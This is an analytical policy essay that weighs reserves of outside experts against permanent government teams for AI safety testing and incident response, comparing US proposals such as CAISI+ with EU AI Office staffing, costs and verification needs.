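The case for relying on outsiders comes mainly from O'Brien and colleagues. They think that keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at salaries competitive with industry would be too expensive and probably impossible under federal pay ceilings. They also argue that the most current knowledge is outside government, that a reserve can change its mix of skills as threats change, and that an administration cutting its workforce is unlikely to hire these specialists permanently. They still call permanent teams important, and say the government urgently needs ways to employ more people on preventing AI risks.

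Their claim about cost depends on the salary. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 each, 300 specialists would cost $105 million a year. At $1 million each, closer to what the best-paid researchers might expect, they would cost $300 million. The first sum is more than ten times the US testing centre's budget, but the government already spends $200–300 million a year running one supercomputing facility at Oak Ridge. Calling the specialists "prohibitively expensive" is therefore a judgement about priorities. The pay ceiling, however, is set by law, although Congress could change it.

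The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by one of its policy fellows, proposes enlarging the American centre into CAISI+. It would have 80–150 technical staff and separate directorates for evaluation, emergency response and research. The director would advise the president on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior security officials. CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. If each cost $350,000 a year, the technical staff would make up about a third to two-fifths of the running costs. Much of the rest would presumably go on support staff and on computers secure enough to hold a developer's unreleased model.

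The memo argues that ad hoc consultation with industry can't provide sustained, independent assessment or coordinate an emergency. That is right about independence but less convincing as an argument against an organised reserve, which the memo doesn't discuss. The plan gives emergency response its own directorate, but its staffing breakdown covers only research, security testing, policy and support. The security testers would therefore have to handle emergencies as well.

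The memo's timetable shows that a permanent team can't be set up in time for an incident next month. The centre would recruit the technical staff 12 to 18 months after starting. The memo set a target of full capacity by early 2027, but in November 2026 the existing centre was still operating on $10 million a year.

These two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because one rejects hundreds of permanent specialists and the other asks for at most 150. American advocates of reserves have generally wanted permanent staff too. The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) proposed a civilian digital reserve whose members would work at least 38 days a year, and said that part-timers were no substitute for full-time employees. ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* pairs a statutory reserve of cleared experts with permanent structures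 in the defence department. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of top outside experts, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* says the reserve will use private-sector talent as needed.

In Europe the argument is mostly about routine supervision. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts also asked in an open letter for the team to grow from 36 to 160, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). This may not be the letter that researchers and campaigners sent in July to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. CERNAI, a centre at the University of Pavia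 whose director signed the July letter, lists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories and describes it as a call to use the Commission's enforcement powers in full. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, gives the same account, and neither mentions a staffing number.

The Commission has asked for less. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the addition as 38 officials. Soares explains that these are proposed posts that depend on the 2027 EU budget, and that they are separate from the existing safety team, which also has 38 people. If all the new staff joined that team, it would have 76 people, a little under half of 160. Transformer also used the figure 160 in 2025, when it reported that this might be too few, but it was counting staff across the whole AI Office.

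Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the July letter, told Soares that with about 35 enforcement staff, the Office should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. That would probably do more in the first year than new posts, since the Office has to recruit on fixed EU pay scales. But the team would still have to check what those companies tell it. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing use and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what the companies themselves declare (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Verification goes on all year, so it counts as a large *v* in the cost rule, and the case for 160 staff holds even without incidents.

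More staff wouldn't remove every obstacle. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether regulators could enforce the Act over the Hugging Face breach, as Uuk notes in an earlier issue. Even 160 supervisors would first have to work out whether they had the power to investigate.

The factual disagreements are about how many good people governments can hire, how quickly those people's knowledge goes out of date, and how often incidents will happen. UK AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff on salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, so it has built a team of the size the Federation of American Scientists wants despite paying less than industry. That doesn't show that several hundred people would join on similar pay. There is almost no evidence beyond opinion on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Access to unreleased models should keep evaluators'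 knowledge fairly fresh, and a reservist who works on one company's products isn't necessarily current on a rival's. The value of *p* depends on how often incidents happen, and one summer's incidents are a poor basis for estimating it.

Better data would narrow those gaps but would not remove the differences in priorities. O'Brien and colleagues focus on getting through a national security crisis, while the European groups want regulators who can routinely check companies' claims. A government that cares mainly about crises will accept less supervision in exchange for a cheaper reserve. If it wants independent testing all year, it will pay for permanent staff, who can also handle much of its incident response.

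The larger plans would also draw on the same people. Growing the American centre from just over 20 staff to between 80 and 150, and the EU's supervisors from 36 to 160, would take roughly 180 to 250 more specialists. Transformer found that at least two people moved from the EU AI Office to UK AISI in 2025. The institutes would fill some posts by hiring from each other, so the number of people able to help with an incident affecting all of them would rise by less than the planned growth in staff.
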